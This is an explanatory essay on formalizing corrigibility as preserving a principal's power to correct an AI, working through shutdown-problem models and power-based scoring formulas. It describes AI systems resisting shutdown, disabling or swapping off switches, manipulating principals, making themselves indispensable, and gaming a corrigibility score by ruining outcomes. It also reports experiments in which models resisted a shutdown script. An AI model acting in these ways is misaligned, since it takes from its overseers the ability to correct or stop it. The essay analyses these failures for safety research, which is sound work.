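# Formalizing corrigibility as preserving a principal's power to correct an AI

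## What a corrigibility formula must capture

A corrigible AI system accepts and supports correction, redirection and shutdown by its principal, the person or group responsible for it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein et al., 2015) introduced the notion, as a workshop paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. When programmers find a bug in ordinary software, they stop the program and edit it, but a system as capable as its programmers might be able to interfere.

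The 2015 paper left the problem unsolved. Since then, several researchers have tried to measure corrigibility as a number: how much the principal's choices influence the world, how many goals the principal can attain, or how far the principal can change what the AI does. Engineers can put such a number into a training objective or use it to compare two designs. But a capable system may raise the number in ways the formula's designer never considered, so the formula has to give sensible answers in cases far from the ones that inspired it.

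### Why an agent would resist correction

Suppose an AI picks its actions to maximize the expected value of some quantity U. For almost any U, the AI gets more of it by running than by stopping, and more by keeping U as its goal than by letting someone replace that goal. This is true even if the AI has no survival instinct, because, as Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", a line that *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats. If the AI's makers intended U\* but wrote U, the AI has the same incentive even if it understands their mistake. Switching to U\* scores badly under U, so an AI that has noticed the difference has a reason to hide it.

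The scope of this argument is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for human preferences, so showing that survival serves one goal does not show that it serves the whole set. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to the formal version, arguing that a theorem about what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about how a particular agent will behave.

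The experimental evidence is also mixed. In experiments that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in three models once the instructions explained how to comply. Thorstad concludes that these results are weak evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake, and that seems right.

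Someone writing a formula can rely on a weaker claim, though. The formula will be part of what the AI pursues, so whether the resulting goal rewards resistance matters much more than whether most goals do. In a small model, one can calculate whether it does.

### The 2015 desiderata and the shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues list four requirements for a corrigible agent. It should tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not manipulate or deceive its principal. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least report the breakage. And it should preserve the principal's ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

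To get something they could calculate with, they shrank all this to a three-step problem. The AI takes a first action. The principal then presses a shutdown button or leaves it alone, and the AI observes which. Finally the AI takes a second action, which may or may not amount to shutting down. The principal has written down a utility function U_N for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. (The paper concedes that writing U_S is hard in its own right: should an AI halfway through constructing a building drop everything at once?) The task is to combine the two into a single U that meets five desiderata:

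1. U gives the AI reason to shut down if the principal presses the button.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself, or to cause the press in some other way.
4. U gives it reason to build subagents and successor systems only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the AI maximizes U_N.

The third is needed because an AI that wants to be shut down could still be dangerous. If it cannot reach its own button, it might do something terrible to frighten the principal into pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, think this worry is less serious than it looks and propose building AIs that want to be shut down, so that one that escapes control turns itself off.

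If the two functions are combined in the obvious way, using U_N when the button stays unpressed and a fixed utility c for shutting down when the principal presses it, the AI has an incentive to manipulate the principal unless c falls within a limited range. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and the principal presses the button half the time. If the AI doesn't interfere, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c, or 5 + 0.5c. Suppose it can also persuade the principal not to press the button, which lowers the chance of a press to 10% but reduces the value of normal operation by 1. Its expected utility is then 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, or 8.1 + 0.1c, which is higher than if it doesn't interfere whenever c is below 7.75. If it instead provokes the principal, with the same reduction, and raises the chance of a press to 90%, its expected utility is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c, or 0.9 + 0.9c, which is higher than if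 it doesn't interfere whenever c is above 10.25. The AI therefore prefers not to interfere only if c is between 7.75 and 10.25. This range shrinks as manipulation takes less effort, and a very capable system could presumably persuade people with little effort. If manipulation reduces the value of normal operation by only 0.1, c must be between 9.775 and 10.025, and if there is no reduction, c must be exactly 10.

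Soares and colleagues prove both halves of this in general. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, later derived a broader result about an agent that can prevent the button from being pressed, leave it alone, or press it. If the agent's preferences meet six conditions, it prevents the press when it prefers what it expects to follow from an unpressed button, and presses the button itself when it prefers what it expects to follow from a pressed one. *The Law of Stop* (2026) draws the corollary that patience and the ability to discriminate between options, both of which make an agent useful, can strengthen its incentive to tamper. One of Thornley's conditions is that the agent does not mind tampering as such. Thorstad objects that an agent that cares about human preferences would mind, at least once a human had asked it to stop. The difficulty then becomes specifying "cares about human preferences"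 well enough for a machine to optimize it.

Soares and colleagues reject explicit penalties for deception or for blocking the button because the underlying incentive survives. The AI still gains if the principal believes something false, so the penalty gives it a reason to look for ways to cause false beliefs that the written definition of deception doesn't cover.

### Two early answers

Utility indifference, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, recalculates the shutdown payoff so that neither outcome is ever worth steering towards. Write a₁ for the AI's first action. If the button stays unpressed, the AI receives U_N. If the principal presses it, the AI receives U_S + f(a₁), where

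f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁].

Here E[… | …] is the average of the first quantity given the conditions after the bar. The correction f adds the value the AI would have expected from normal operation and subtracts the value it expects from shutting down. The AI then expects the same value whether or not the button is pressed, so it will not give up even a tiny amount of value to make a press more or less likely. It still shuts down when the principal presses the button, because f does not depend on its second action.

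Arbital's *Utility indifference* also requires the AI to want to keep the switch when it can modify itself. The formula does not ensure this. Suppose the AI is writing control software for heavy machinery, and leaving out the stop command would raise U_N by 0.01 but lower U_S by 1,000 if the principal ever presses the button. The correction f rises by 1,000.01 to compensate, so the AI gains 0.01 even if the button is pressed. It therefore leaves out the stop command, which violates the fourth desideratum.

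The other fault is that an AI with this utility function acts as though the button will certainly stay unpressed. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss worth 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If the AI just watches, its expected value is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so its expected value becomes 10 and it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues suspect that using counterfactual reasoning in place of conditional probability might repair this fault. They are less hopeful about the first, because the compensation that causes it is central to how indifference works.

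Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made the AI uncertain about what its principal wants. In their off-switch game, a robot has a plan but does not know how much the plan is worth to a human. It can carry out the plan at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or announce the plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. A human who chooses well blocks only the bad plans, so waiting avoids the losses. Because the robot aims to maximize value for the human, it has an incentive to wait.

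The robot's incentive to defer to the human depends on how unsure it is about its plan. If the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting at once has an expected value of 2 and waiting for a human who never errs has an expected value of 6, so the incentive to defer is 4. If the robot is 99% confident that the plan is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9, so the incentive falls to 0.1. If the human chooses wrongly one time in twenty, the unsure robot still waits, because waiting is worth 5.5 and acting only 2. The confident robot bypasses the off switch, because waiting is worth 9.4 and acting 9.8, even though the human is equally reliable in both cases. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

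Bypassing the human is sometimes right, as when a self-driving car's only passenger is a toddler. But deference that fades as the AI becomes more certain does not protect against an AI that is confident and wrong. Designers can't solve this by keeping the AI ignorant, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, and more so as its options increase. They also note that the human's decision is the only source of information in their model. If other sources were available, a robot might disable its off switch first, learn what it needed elsewhere, and then decide. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) keeps the uncertainty and adds incomplete preferences.

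Nayebi shows in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that no single reward number, summed over time and maximized, can satisfy all five desiderata across a class of environments that contain an off action, a way to tamper with the reward, and catastrophes that the reward mistakenly counts as good. A single number might still work in a particular environment. The paper also shows that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, since an AI can obey every shutdown command and do harm on average, or ignore the off button and do good on average. A formula that scores how good outcomes are therefore doesn't measure corrigibility.

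### Basic notation

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including whether the button works. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. π denotes the AI's policy, and π₀ denotes the null policy, under which the AI takes no action. The expected value of a quantity is its average over the possible results, weighted by probability. For example, a bet that pays 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of 3.

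The remaining tool is a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that a change in the first item can bring about a change in the second:

V → A → D

V stands for the principal's values, A for the principal's action, and D for the outcome. The AI's policy can interfere at any point along the chain from V to A to D. Suppose the principal is equally likely to want the AI to continue or to stop, and has a button for each. If the AI doesn't interfere, she gets what she wants every time. If it disconnects the buttons and always continues, A no longer affects D, and she gets what she wants half the time. If it pressures her into pressing "continue" whatever she thinks, V no longer affects A, and she again gets what she wants half the time. But if it changes V so that she sincerely wants it to continue, she gets what she wants every time. A formula that counted only satisfied wishes would therefore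 score this last case as highly as no interference.

### The choices and the tests

Anyone who writes a corrigibility formula has to settle six questions, and leaving one out of the text usually means settling it by accident.

1. Which power should the AI preserve? Correction power is the principal's ability to change what the AI itself does. General power is the ability to attain goals of any kind in the world. In the diagram, the choice fixes what D includes.
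2. Which measure? Counterfactual influence is how much outcomes would have differed had the principal chosen differently. Channel-capacity empowerment is the most information, in bits, that the principal's actions can carry about the resulting state. Attainable utility is how well the principal could achieve a given goal from the present state.
3. Which possible goals? Most measures ask how the principal would fare with goals other than her actual ones, and so need a goal distribution, a set of goals with a weight on each.
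4. Which baseline? Power goes up or down relative to something, often the world under the null policy. Nayebi uses a world in which the AI does nothing for a single step, which can differ a great deal from one in which it never acts at all.
5. Which time? A formula may count the principal's power now, at the next step, or over the whole future, and a long horizon can justify taking power away today in return for more later.
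6. Maximize or constrain? The AI might push the measure as high as it can, or pursue its task subject to a limit on how far the measure may fall. A third option is to train corrigibility as a disposition and use the formula only to check the result.

Four tests have caught out candidate formulas, and a good one has to pass them all.

- Manipulation: the score should fall when the AI changes the principal's values, beliefs or choices in a way that bypasses her own judgement, even if she ends up content.
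- Freedom to commit: the AI should not lose score by helping the principal do something irreversible that she has chosen, such as selling a house, merely because she has fewer options afterwards.
- Resource acquisition: the AI should not gain score by piling up money, energy or territory that the principal never asked for, on the ground that she could now do more.
- Self-modification: the score should cover successor systems, so that the AI cannot keep a perfect record while it rewrites itself, or builds another agent, beyond the principal's power to correct.

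## Which power to preserve

A principal's power over her AI and her power over the rest of the world usually rise together, because an AI that she can direct helps her get other things done. But a capable system that optimizes one of them may reduce the other. Whoever writes a corrigibility formula therefore has to choose whether it should preserve her power to correct the AI or her general power.

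### Power over the AI's policy

Alex Turner (2021), in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, measures how many different policies the principal could get the AI to follow by some later time. He models the principal and the AI as two players whose actions can change each other's policies. The rules by which an action changes a policy belong to the environment, so neither player controls them. The AI's policy-modification corrigibility by time n is

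max I(π_H ; π_n | s, π).

Here π_H is the principal's present policy, π_n is the AI's policy at time n, s is the present state, and π is the AI's present policy. I is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing π_H would reveal about π_n. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions on the policies that the principal can think of and carry out. The formula is similar to channel-capacity empowerment, but with the AI's later policy in place of the state of the world.

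Suppose the principal has a "continue" button and a "stop" button, and pressing either one overwrites the AI's policy. If both buttons work, she can bring about two policies, and the score is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If the AI disconnects them, the score is 0. Suppose instead that the AI can override her, so that half of her presses on "stop" leave it running. The maximum occurs when she presses "stop" 40% of the time. The AI then ends up stopped 20% of the time, so there are 0.72 bits of uncertainty about its final policy. The random override accounts for 0.40 of those bits, so the score is 0.32 bits.

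The score depends on the buttons overwriting the policy. If the AI instead followed a fixed rule of stopping when she presses "stop", its policy would be the same whichever button she pressed, and the score would be 0. Turner intends this result. He gives the example of an AI that jumps left whenever the human does, which he doesn't count as particularly corrigible. But the result also means the measure gives no credit for ordinary obedience.

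The score also doesn't depend on whether the principal would want any of the available policies. If the AI swaps the two buttons, so that "stop" makes it continue, she still has 1 bit. One commenter on Turner's post imagined 10³⁰ good policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. Free choice among the good ones is worth about 100 bits and free choice among the bad ones about 166, so an AI that offers only the bad ones scores higher. Another commenter pointed out that an AI could lock the principal in a box with a password-protected computer that gives complete control over the AI. The score would be high because she could in principle type the right password. The same commenter expected an AI that maximized the score to start by letting her edit its behaviour in situations that will never arise. Turner replied that he was measuring only "a shard" of corrigibility, and he warns in his post that the measure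 isn't safe for a smart AI to optimize.

### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, narrow the question to whether the AI keeps running, and bring the principal's interests into the definition. They start from the three-step shutdown problem of Soares and colleagues. H = 0 means that the principal requests shutdown, and S = 0 means that the AI and any subagents have shut down. U is the principal's actual utility, with 0 as a neutral level, and U with S set to 0 is the utility she would get if the AI shut down. A policy is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

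- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that we set H to 0 by hand, so the AI must shut down even if the request comes in circumstances where this principal would never have made it.
- Vigilance: with probability 1, the principal requests shutdown whenever the information she has makes the expected value of U lower than the expected value of U with S set to 0. She may also request it when she doesn't need to.
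- Caution: the expected value of U with S set to 0 is at least 0.

Carey and Everitt prove that such a policy never has a negative expected value for the principal. Whenever she expects letting the AI proceed to be worse than shutting it down, she asks it to shut down and it does. Her expected value is therefore at least as high as it would be if the AI always shut down, which caution guarantees is 0 or more.

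To apply this to the two buttons, suppose the principal is equally likely to want the AI to run or not. Running is worth 1 to her if she wants it and −3 if she doesn't, and shutdown is normally worth 0. The table compares six things the AI might do, with the buttons overwriting its policy as before.

| What the AI does | Policy-modification corrigibility | Shutdown instructable? | Expected value to the principal |
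|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the buttons | 1 bit | Yes | 0.5 |
| Disconnects the buttons and continues | 0 bits | No, it fails obedience | −1 |
| Pressures her irresistibly into pressing "continue" | 0 bits | No, it fails vigilance | −1 |
| Swaps the buttons without telling her | 1 bit | No, it fails obedience | −1.5 |
| Arranges for shutdown to cost her 5 | 1 bit | No, it fails caution | −1 |
| Shuts down for good whatever she presses | 0 bits | Yes | 0 |

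An AI could make shutdown worth −5 to the principal by taking over the heating of her house in winter. If she doesn't want the AI running, leaving it on is worth −3 to her, so she leaves it on even if she is vigilant. Carey and Everitt added the caution condition to stop an AI from making itself indispensable in this way. Policy-modification corrigibility doesn't capture this problem because it ignores how much a correction would harm the principal.

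The better results depend on vigilance and caution, which both refer to U, the principal's true utility. As Carey and Everitt acknowledge, anyone who could write U down could build an AI to maximize it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. In practice, a designer would have to approximate the two conditions, for instance by having AI advisers debate a plan's merits in front of the principal, or by penalizing large and irreversible effects. The conditions do have one practical advantage: they concern the AI's actions and their effects, not its intentions, so a designer can test them without looking inside the system.

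*Shutdown instructability* also differs from correctly guessing what the principal wants. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user's request and then does the opposite of what she asks. It can work out from the manipulated request whether she really wants to talk, so it shuts down exactly when it should. But if her values changed so that she only wanted it to obey her, the same behaviour would be worth −1 to her, compared with 0 for shutdown. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI meets the obedience and vigilance conditions if and only if leaving it on is at least as good for the principal as shutting it down, under every change in her values and behaviour that doesn't make her less vigilant.

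*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) treats corrigibility as accepting updates to the AI's goal. It constructs a corrigible version of an ordinary goal. The AI predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent an update without losing any reward by doing so, and this prediction also determines its reward if it accepts the update, so it gains nothing by resisting. Two experiments in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares, showed that an AI can learn such goals and that they produce the intended behaviour. The AI's usefulness comes entirely from the designer's original goal.

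### The case for a broader power

The result about obedience and vigilance guarantees only that the principal does no worse than she would with the AI switched off. An AI that shuts down permanently meets all the conditions, and a principal who can correct her AI but do nothing else with it has gained little by building it. This is a reason to ask whether a wider notion of power could make the AI useful as well as correctable.

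*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes training language models and similar systems with the overriding objective of empowering the principal to guide, correct and control them, including their architecture, goals, actions and the consequences of those actions. An appendix lists short stories, each with a verdict on whether the AI behaves corrigibly. In one, the principal tells the AI to draw pictures of cats. The AI draws them, even though cat pictures may seem unrelated to her power to correct it, because her spoken commands are part of that power and ignoring even one would reduce it. On this view, an AI that cared only about its principal's power to correct it would do useful work whenever she asked.

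Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, consider people's power in general, not just their power to correct the AI. Their AI tries to increase the range of goals people could attain, without knowing or guessing what they actually want. The working hypothesis is that this would make it "not only safe but also useful". An AI that reliably follows orders adds to that range, because a person can then attain whatever she can tell it to do.

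One example shows how a helpful habit can follow from the score alone. A human wants the AI to do either A or B, and makes a mistake 10% of the time at each step. The AI can act on her first order, or it can ask her to confirm one or more times and start again if she doesn't. Each step of delay multiplies the value of the result by 0.99. Acting on the first order gives each goal a score of 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89. Asking once raises this to 0.964, but asking twice gives only 0.958. The AI therefore asks once and then obeys, although nobody told it to ask.

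There is little evidence of usefulness so far. Potham and Harms wrote the verdicts on the stories in their paper themselves, and they have only proposed their programme of experiments. Heitzig and Potham derive their results in toy models where the AI already has a good model of how people behave, and they call for independent attempts to break the approach.

### Where the two powers come apart

Suppose a principal could attain any one of 8 goals without her AI's help, which gives her 3 bits of general power. She also has a working off switch, which adds 1 bit because she can combine each goal with having the AI on or off. Her total is then 4 bits. The AI has an investment plan that would make her rich enough to attain any one of 1,024 goals, or 10 bits, but it expects her to switch it off before the plan is complete. If it removes the switch and completes the plan, her general power rises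 from 4 bits to 10, but her correction power falls from 1 bit to 0.

Heitzig and Potham find a similar incentive in their proposal. In their model, a human has more general power while the AI is running than while it isn't, and the AI can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most settings of the model, the AI disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would make the human's loss of power permanent. It leaves the pause button working unless the human is too likely to use either button or the AI's help is worth too much. Heitzig and Potham list refusing to be destroyed "or even paused" among the possible effects of their objective, and say it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase human power overall.

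That defence relies on the AI's own estimate of how much power people have with and without it. The estimate may be wrong, and Heitzig and Potham themselves warn that flaws in training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of the world. An off switch is meant partly to protect people from an AI that overrates its own usefulness, and it can't do that if it works only when the AI agrees that people would be better off without it. As a measure of corrigibility, general power therefore fails Soares and colleagues' first requirement, which is that the AI tolerate attempts to turn it off.

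The opposite failure is less dangerous. An AI could keep its off switch working and do nothing else. It would be obedient, the principal would have nothing to be vigilant about, and she would lose nothing by shutting it down. If she could also reprogram it, its policy-modification corrigibility would be as high as her programming ability allows. Yet her general power would stay at 4 bits. She would have 3 of those without the AI, and the fourth is the ability to turn off an idle AI.

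### The refrigerator door

Potham and Harms apply the power to correct to a household decision. An AI notices that the refrigerator door is open and the food inside is getting warm. Nobody has told the AI what to do. The principal may have left the door open by mistake, or she may have wanted it open, which is plausible given that it is open.

The AI considers what she could still put right afterwards, without trying to settle which is more likely. In the story, whether its action happens to match her wishes doesn't affect how much power she has to correct it. If it closes the door and she wanted it open, she can open it again, waste the electricity and let the food warm up later. If it leaves the door open and she wanted it closed, the food spoils and she can't undo that. So the AI closes the door and tells her, in case she had a reason for leaving it open that won't wait.

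An AI that maximized her expected satisfaction might decide differently. Suppose closing the door against her wishes would reduce her satisfaction by 2, letting the food spoil against her wishes would reduce it by 10, and the AI is 90% sure that she wants the door open. The expected reduction is 0.9 × 2, or 1.8, if it closes the door and 0.1 × 10, or 1, if it leaves the door open, so this AI leaves it open. The AI in the story closes the door because that keeps both cold and warm food available, while leaving it open eventually makes cold food impossible.

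But those options concern food, and closing the door doesn't change which policies the principal can give the AI or whether she can shut it down, so neither policy-modification corrigibility nor shutdown instructability covers it. The story's answer depends on treating the spoiled food as a consequence of the AI's inaction, and so as something the principal should be able to correct. A capable AI could have prevented many things, and if each of them counts as a consequence of its inaction, the power to correct the AI expands until it is hard to distinguish from general power.

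In another of Potham and Harms's stories, the AI believes that the principal is running out of groceries and reasons that hunger would make her worse at correcting it, so it buys her favourite foods. They judge this not corrigible, because the AI should have suggested a shopping trip instead of acting on her behalf. Yet they approve of an AI that removes a rusty nail from the garage wall in case she injures herself and can't correct it. In both stories, the AI acts unasked so that she can still correct it. The cases seem to differ, perhaps in how far the AI takes over her affairs, but a formula that measured only her power to correct the AI would need an extra term to capture the difference.

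### What each choice costs

A designer who chooses correction power has to get usefulness from a separate goal and decide how to combine the two. Adding their scores is risky because a weight on correction power that is safe for one AI may be too low for a more capable one. In the investment example, the AI keeps the switch only if each bit of correction power counts for more than 6 bits of general power. If the plan were worth another 10 bits, each bit of correction power would have to count for more than 16. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values* avoids choosing a weight by giving the switch its own utility, which takes priority over the task.

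Selling a house or building up a fortune mostly doesn't affect the principal's power to correct the AI, so the tests of commitment and resource acquisition are easier to pass. Self-modification is harder because Turner's formula refers to the policy of one AI. If that AI builds a second agent, its own policy remains as easy to change as before, so the formula shows no loss of correction power. Carey and Everitt include subagents in their definition of shutdown, but someone still has to define shutdown for a system that has delegated its work to others.

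Manipulation is also a problem for the narrow choice, because an AI can respect the off switch and still manipulate its principal about other things. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI that cures cancer while manipulating its principal into giving it more computing power. This AI can meet their conditions as long as the benefits outweigh the harm. Trying to increase correction power can even give an AI a reason to manipulate. In a story from Potham and Harms, the principal gets drunk on Friday nights and is then less able to correct her AI. The AI could secretly give her a drug that removes the desire to drink, which would at first increase her power to correct it. It decides against this because it is cautious about anything that might be manipulation, but a formula for correction power doesn't include that caution.

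Choosing general power removes the need for a separate task goal, but it makes all four tests harder to pass. The principal's score falls when she sells her house and gives up the options that came with it. Her score rises if she receives money she never asked for, or if a successor system she can't correct helps her attain enough other things. Heitzig and Potham accept that their AI might give people false beliefs about how others will behave when accurate beliefs would reduce what those people can attain.

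## Measuring the influence of the principal's choices

Correction power and general power both depend on what would have happened if the principal had chosen differently. In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to define corrigibility by that comparison. His formula appears in a series of essays that opens with *0. CAST* ("corrigibility as singular target"), and it predates the paper he wrote with Potham under nearly the same name. He withdrew the formula in 2025 after finding that an AI could raise its score by ruining the world. The formula still handles several cases that simpler measures get wrong. Its flaw is easy to repeat because it comes from subtracting a baseline.

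The formula can measure either the principal's power to correct the AI or her general power, depending on the outcome D. D stands for whichever part of the world the designer is interested in, which Harms calls the domain. The formula measures part of the principal's correction power if D is only whether the AI keeps running, and general power if D is her diet, her friendships or the state of the planet.

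### Local power

Harms starts with one principal who has particular values, v, in particular circumstances, x. Her values are a function that assigns a number to every outcome. The numbers must all lie within one fixed range, so no set of values can dominate because its numbers are enormous. Her circumstances include everything that comes before her values and her choice, such as her upbringing, any brainwashing, and the AI's policy.

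He then imagines a second set of values, v′, drawn at random from a goal distribution Q that he fixes in advance and weights towards simple values. Her local power is

local power(x, v) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)].

Here d is the outcome if the principal acts as someone with values v would, and d′ is the outcome if she acts as someone with values v′ would. Both outcomes are evaluated using her real values, v. Her choice matters if acting on her own values gets her a much better result than acting on someone else's.

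The formula also requires the rest of the world to respond, in both terms, as though the principal's values were v′. Most of the formula's successes, and its eventual failure, come from this condition. An AI might learn what she wants from her face or her diary and act on that, whatever she tells it to do. Harms wants to give credit only for what her action brings about, so the first term pairs an action that suits v with a world that responds as though she held v′. If the result is still good by v, the world must be responding to the action.

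### Queen Alice's dinner

Harms illustrates this with a queen, Alice, whose servants bring her one of three foods. On a scale from −100 to 100, she values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5%.

Suppose first that the servants bring what Alice orders 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time. She gets pizza with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.15, or 0.645, and cake and broccoli with probability 0.1775 each. The first term is 0.645 × 80 + 0.1775 × 10 − 0.1775 × 50, or 44.5. In the second term, her order is based on random values that are equally likely to favour any food, so each food is equally likely to arrive. The average of 80, 10 and −50 is 13.3, so Alice's local power is 44.5 − 13.3, or about 31.

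| Servants | Order comes from Alice's values | Order comes from other values | Local power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the right food 70% of the time | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
| Always bring what she orders | 70 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Read her mind and ignore her orders | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |

The perfect servants score 70 in the first term rather than 80 because Alice still orders the wrong thing one time in ten. The mind-readers would bring her pizza every night, but the formula has them respond to v′ in both terms, so they bring a random person's favourite in both and the terms cancel. Harms thinks this is right because Alice's orders have no effect on what she eats, so she has no power over it even if she always gets what she wants.

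Two simpler comparisons wrongly rank the mind-readers above the perfectly obedient servants. One, from an earlier attempt by Harms, compares the result of the principal's action with the result of doing nothing. If the mind-readers bring food as soon as Alice orders anything, and going without dinner is worth 0 to her, they score 80 and the obedient servants score 70. The other comparison lets the world respond to her true values in the first term and to v′ in the second. The mind-readers then score 80 − 13.3 = 66.7, and the obedient servants score 56.7. The difference isolates the effect of her action only when the response to her values is the same in both terms.

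Harms also holds Alice's circumstances fixed while he varies her values. To see why, suppose an AI tosses a coin. On heads it makes Alice want pizza and serves pizza, and on tails it makes her want cake and serves cake. Once the coin has come up heads, she gets pizza whatever she wants or orders, so her local power is 0. Averaging over both results of the toss could make it seem that her wishes decide what is served, because she gets the food she wants either way.

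### Buttons and coercion

The same comparison applies to the principal with the "continue" and "stop" buttons, who is equally likely to want either. Let her value be 1 if the AI does what she wants and 0 if it doesn't. When the buttons work, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.5, because random values agree with hers half the time. Her power is 0.5. If the AI disconnects the buttons, both terms are 0.5 and her power is 0.

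Swapping the buttons without telling her makes the first term 0, because she gets the opposite of what she chose, and her power falls to −0.5. Turner's policy-modification corrigibility was the same for swapped and working buttons. An AI that follows a fixed rule of stopping when she presses "stop" also gets full credit under Harms's formula, but not under Turner's measure.

Someone asked Harms why an AI wouldn't force its principal to give orders that are easy to carry out. He answered with another dinner example, in which the AI makes her order pizza whatever her values are. The order drawn from v is then the same as the order drawn from v′, so the two terms are equal and her power is 0. Her measured power therefore falls to 0 if either link in the causal chain from values to action to outcome is broken.

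This measure of power doesn't detect changes in the principal's values. If the AI brainwashes her into wanting it to continue but leaves the buttons working, her power is still 0.5, because v and v′ come from Q, not from her actual mind. Harms used a separate factor for this, which lowers the score as the AI's policy moves her values away from what they would otherwise have been.

### From local power to empowerment

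Local power belongs to one set of values. To get a general figure, Harms averages it over all the values in Q and calls the average power:

power(x) = E[local power(x, v)], with v drawn from Q.

In the Alice example, he lets each food be worth any whole number from −100 to 100 with equal probability. He doesn't work out the average, but it can be calculated. On average, a random person's favourite of the three foods is worth just over 50 to her, her second favourite 0, and her least favourite just under −50. The power is then about 23.5 with servants who are right 70% of the time, about 42.7 with perfect servants, and 0 with mind-readers.

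Empowerment compares policies. It is the power the principal can expect under the AI's policy π, minus the power she could expect under the null policy:

empowerment(π) = E[power(x) | π] − E[power(x) | π₀].

Suppose the AI retrains the 70% servants until they never make a mistake, and they would have stayed as they were without the AI. Its empowerment is then 42.7 − 23.5, or 19.2. The baseline, 23.5, is the same for every policy, so subtracting it alone doesn't change which policy scores highest. It can affect the ranking once Harms multiplies empowerment by the factor for changed values to get his measure of corrigibility.

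He then applied the measure to the three-step shutdown problem of Soares and colleagues. The AI's policy specifies its first action and its response to each combination of what the principal wants and what she does. Even if the AI knows that the principal almost certainly wants it to shut down, it doesn't do so at the first step, because it would then be unable to respond if she asked for something else. In the two-button case, shutting down early gives her a power of 0, while waiting for her order gives her a power of 0.5. So the AI uses its first step to make sure that she can express herself and that it can carry out whatever she asks, and it then shuts down if she asks it to.

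This improves on utility indifference because the AI has a reason to keep the button working. Harms admitted that the answer was incomplete. The AI in the original problem is supposed to do useful work until someone stops it, but this one only prepares for an order. Letting the principal give several orders over time requires combining measures of her power at different moments, which raised new difficulties for him.

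The solution also depends on the AI obeying when the order comes. Harms argued in 2024 that it would. To raise the first term, the AI should follow the order, because the order is its only evidence of v. He thought the AI could do little to lower the second term, since there it sees only v′ and can't tell which v will be used to judge the result. But he noticed that, because of the second term, an AI satisfying one set of values gains if the result is terrible by all the others, and he wasn't sure how much to worry about this.

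### How ruin raises the score

The problem is more serious than he thought. The AI doesn't need to know which values will be used to evaluate the second term, because some outcomes are bad by nearly all of them. It can also recognize when it is in the second term, because the order and the values it observes both come from v′ there and so match, while in the first term they usually don't. An AI can therefore carry out the order when it conflicts with what the principal seems to want, and make the world as bad as possible when the two agree.

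Harms made this argument in algebra. The numbers in the example below are not his.

Suppose a principal owns a plot of land and wants it to become either a garden or a playground. Q gives the two possibilities equal weight. The one she wants is worth 1 to her, the other is worth 0, and a plot with poisoned soil is worth −1 whichever she wants. Her order always reveals what she wants, but the AI can also infer this from other evidence.

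If the AI obeys, the first term is 1, because v determines both the order and how the result is scored. In the second term, v′ determines the order instead, and it agrees with v half the time, so the term is 0.5. The principal's power is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Under the ruinous policy, her power is 1.0, twice what it is under obedience. In the first term, the order comes from v and the AI sees the values v′. When these agree, which happens half the time, the AI poisons the soil. Otherwise it carries out the order. The first term is therefore 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0. In the second term, the order and the values always agree, so the AI always poisons the soil and the term is −1. Subtracting the second term from the first gives 0 − (−1) = 1.0.

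People mostly ask for what they want, so the principal's order will usually match her values, and when it does, the AI will poison the soil. The AI follows her order only if she asks for the wrong thing by mistake.

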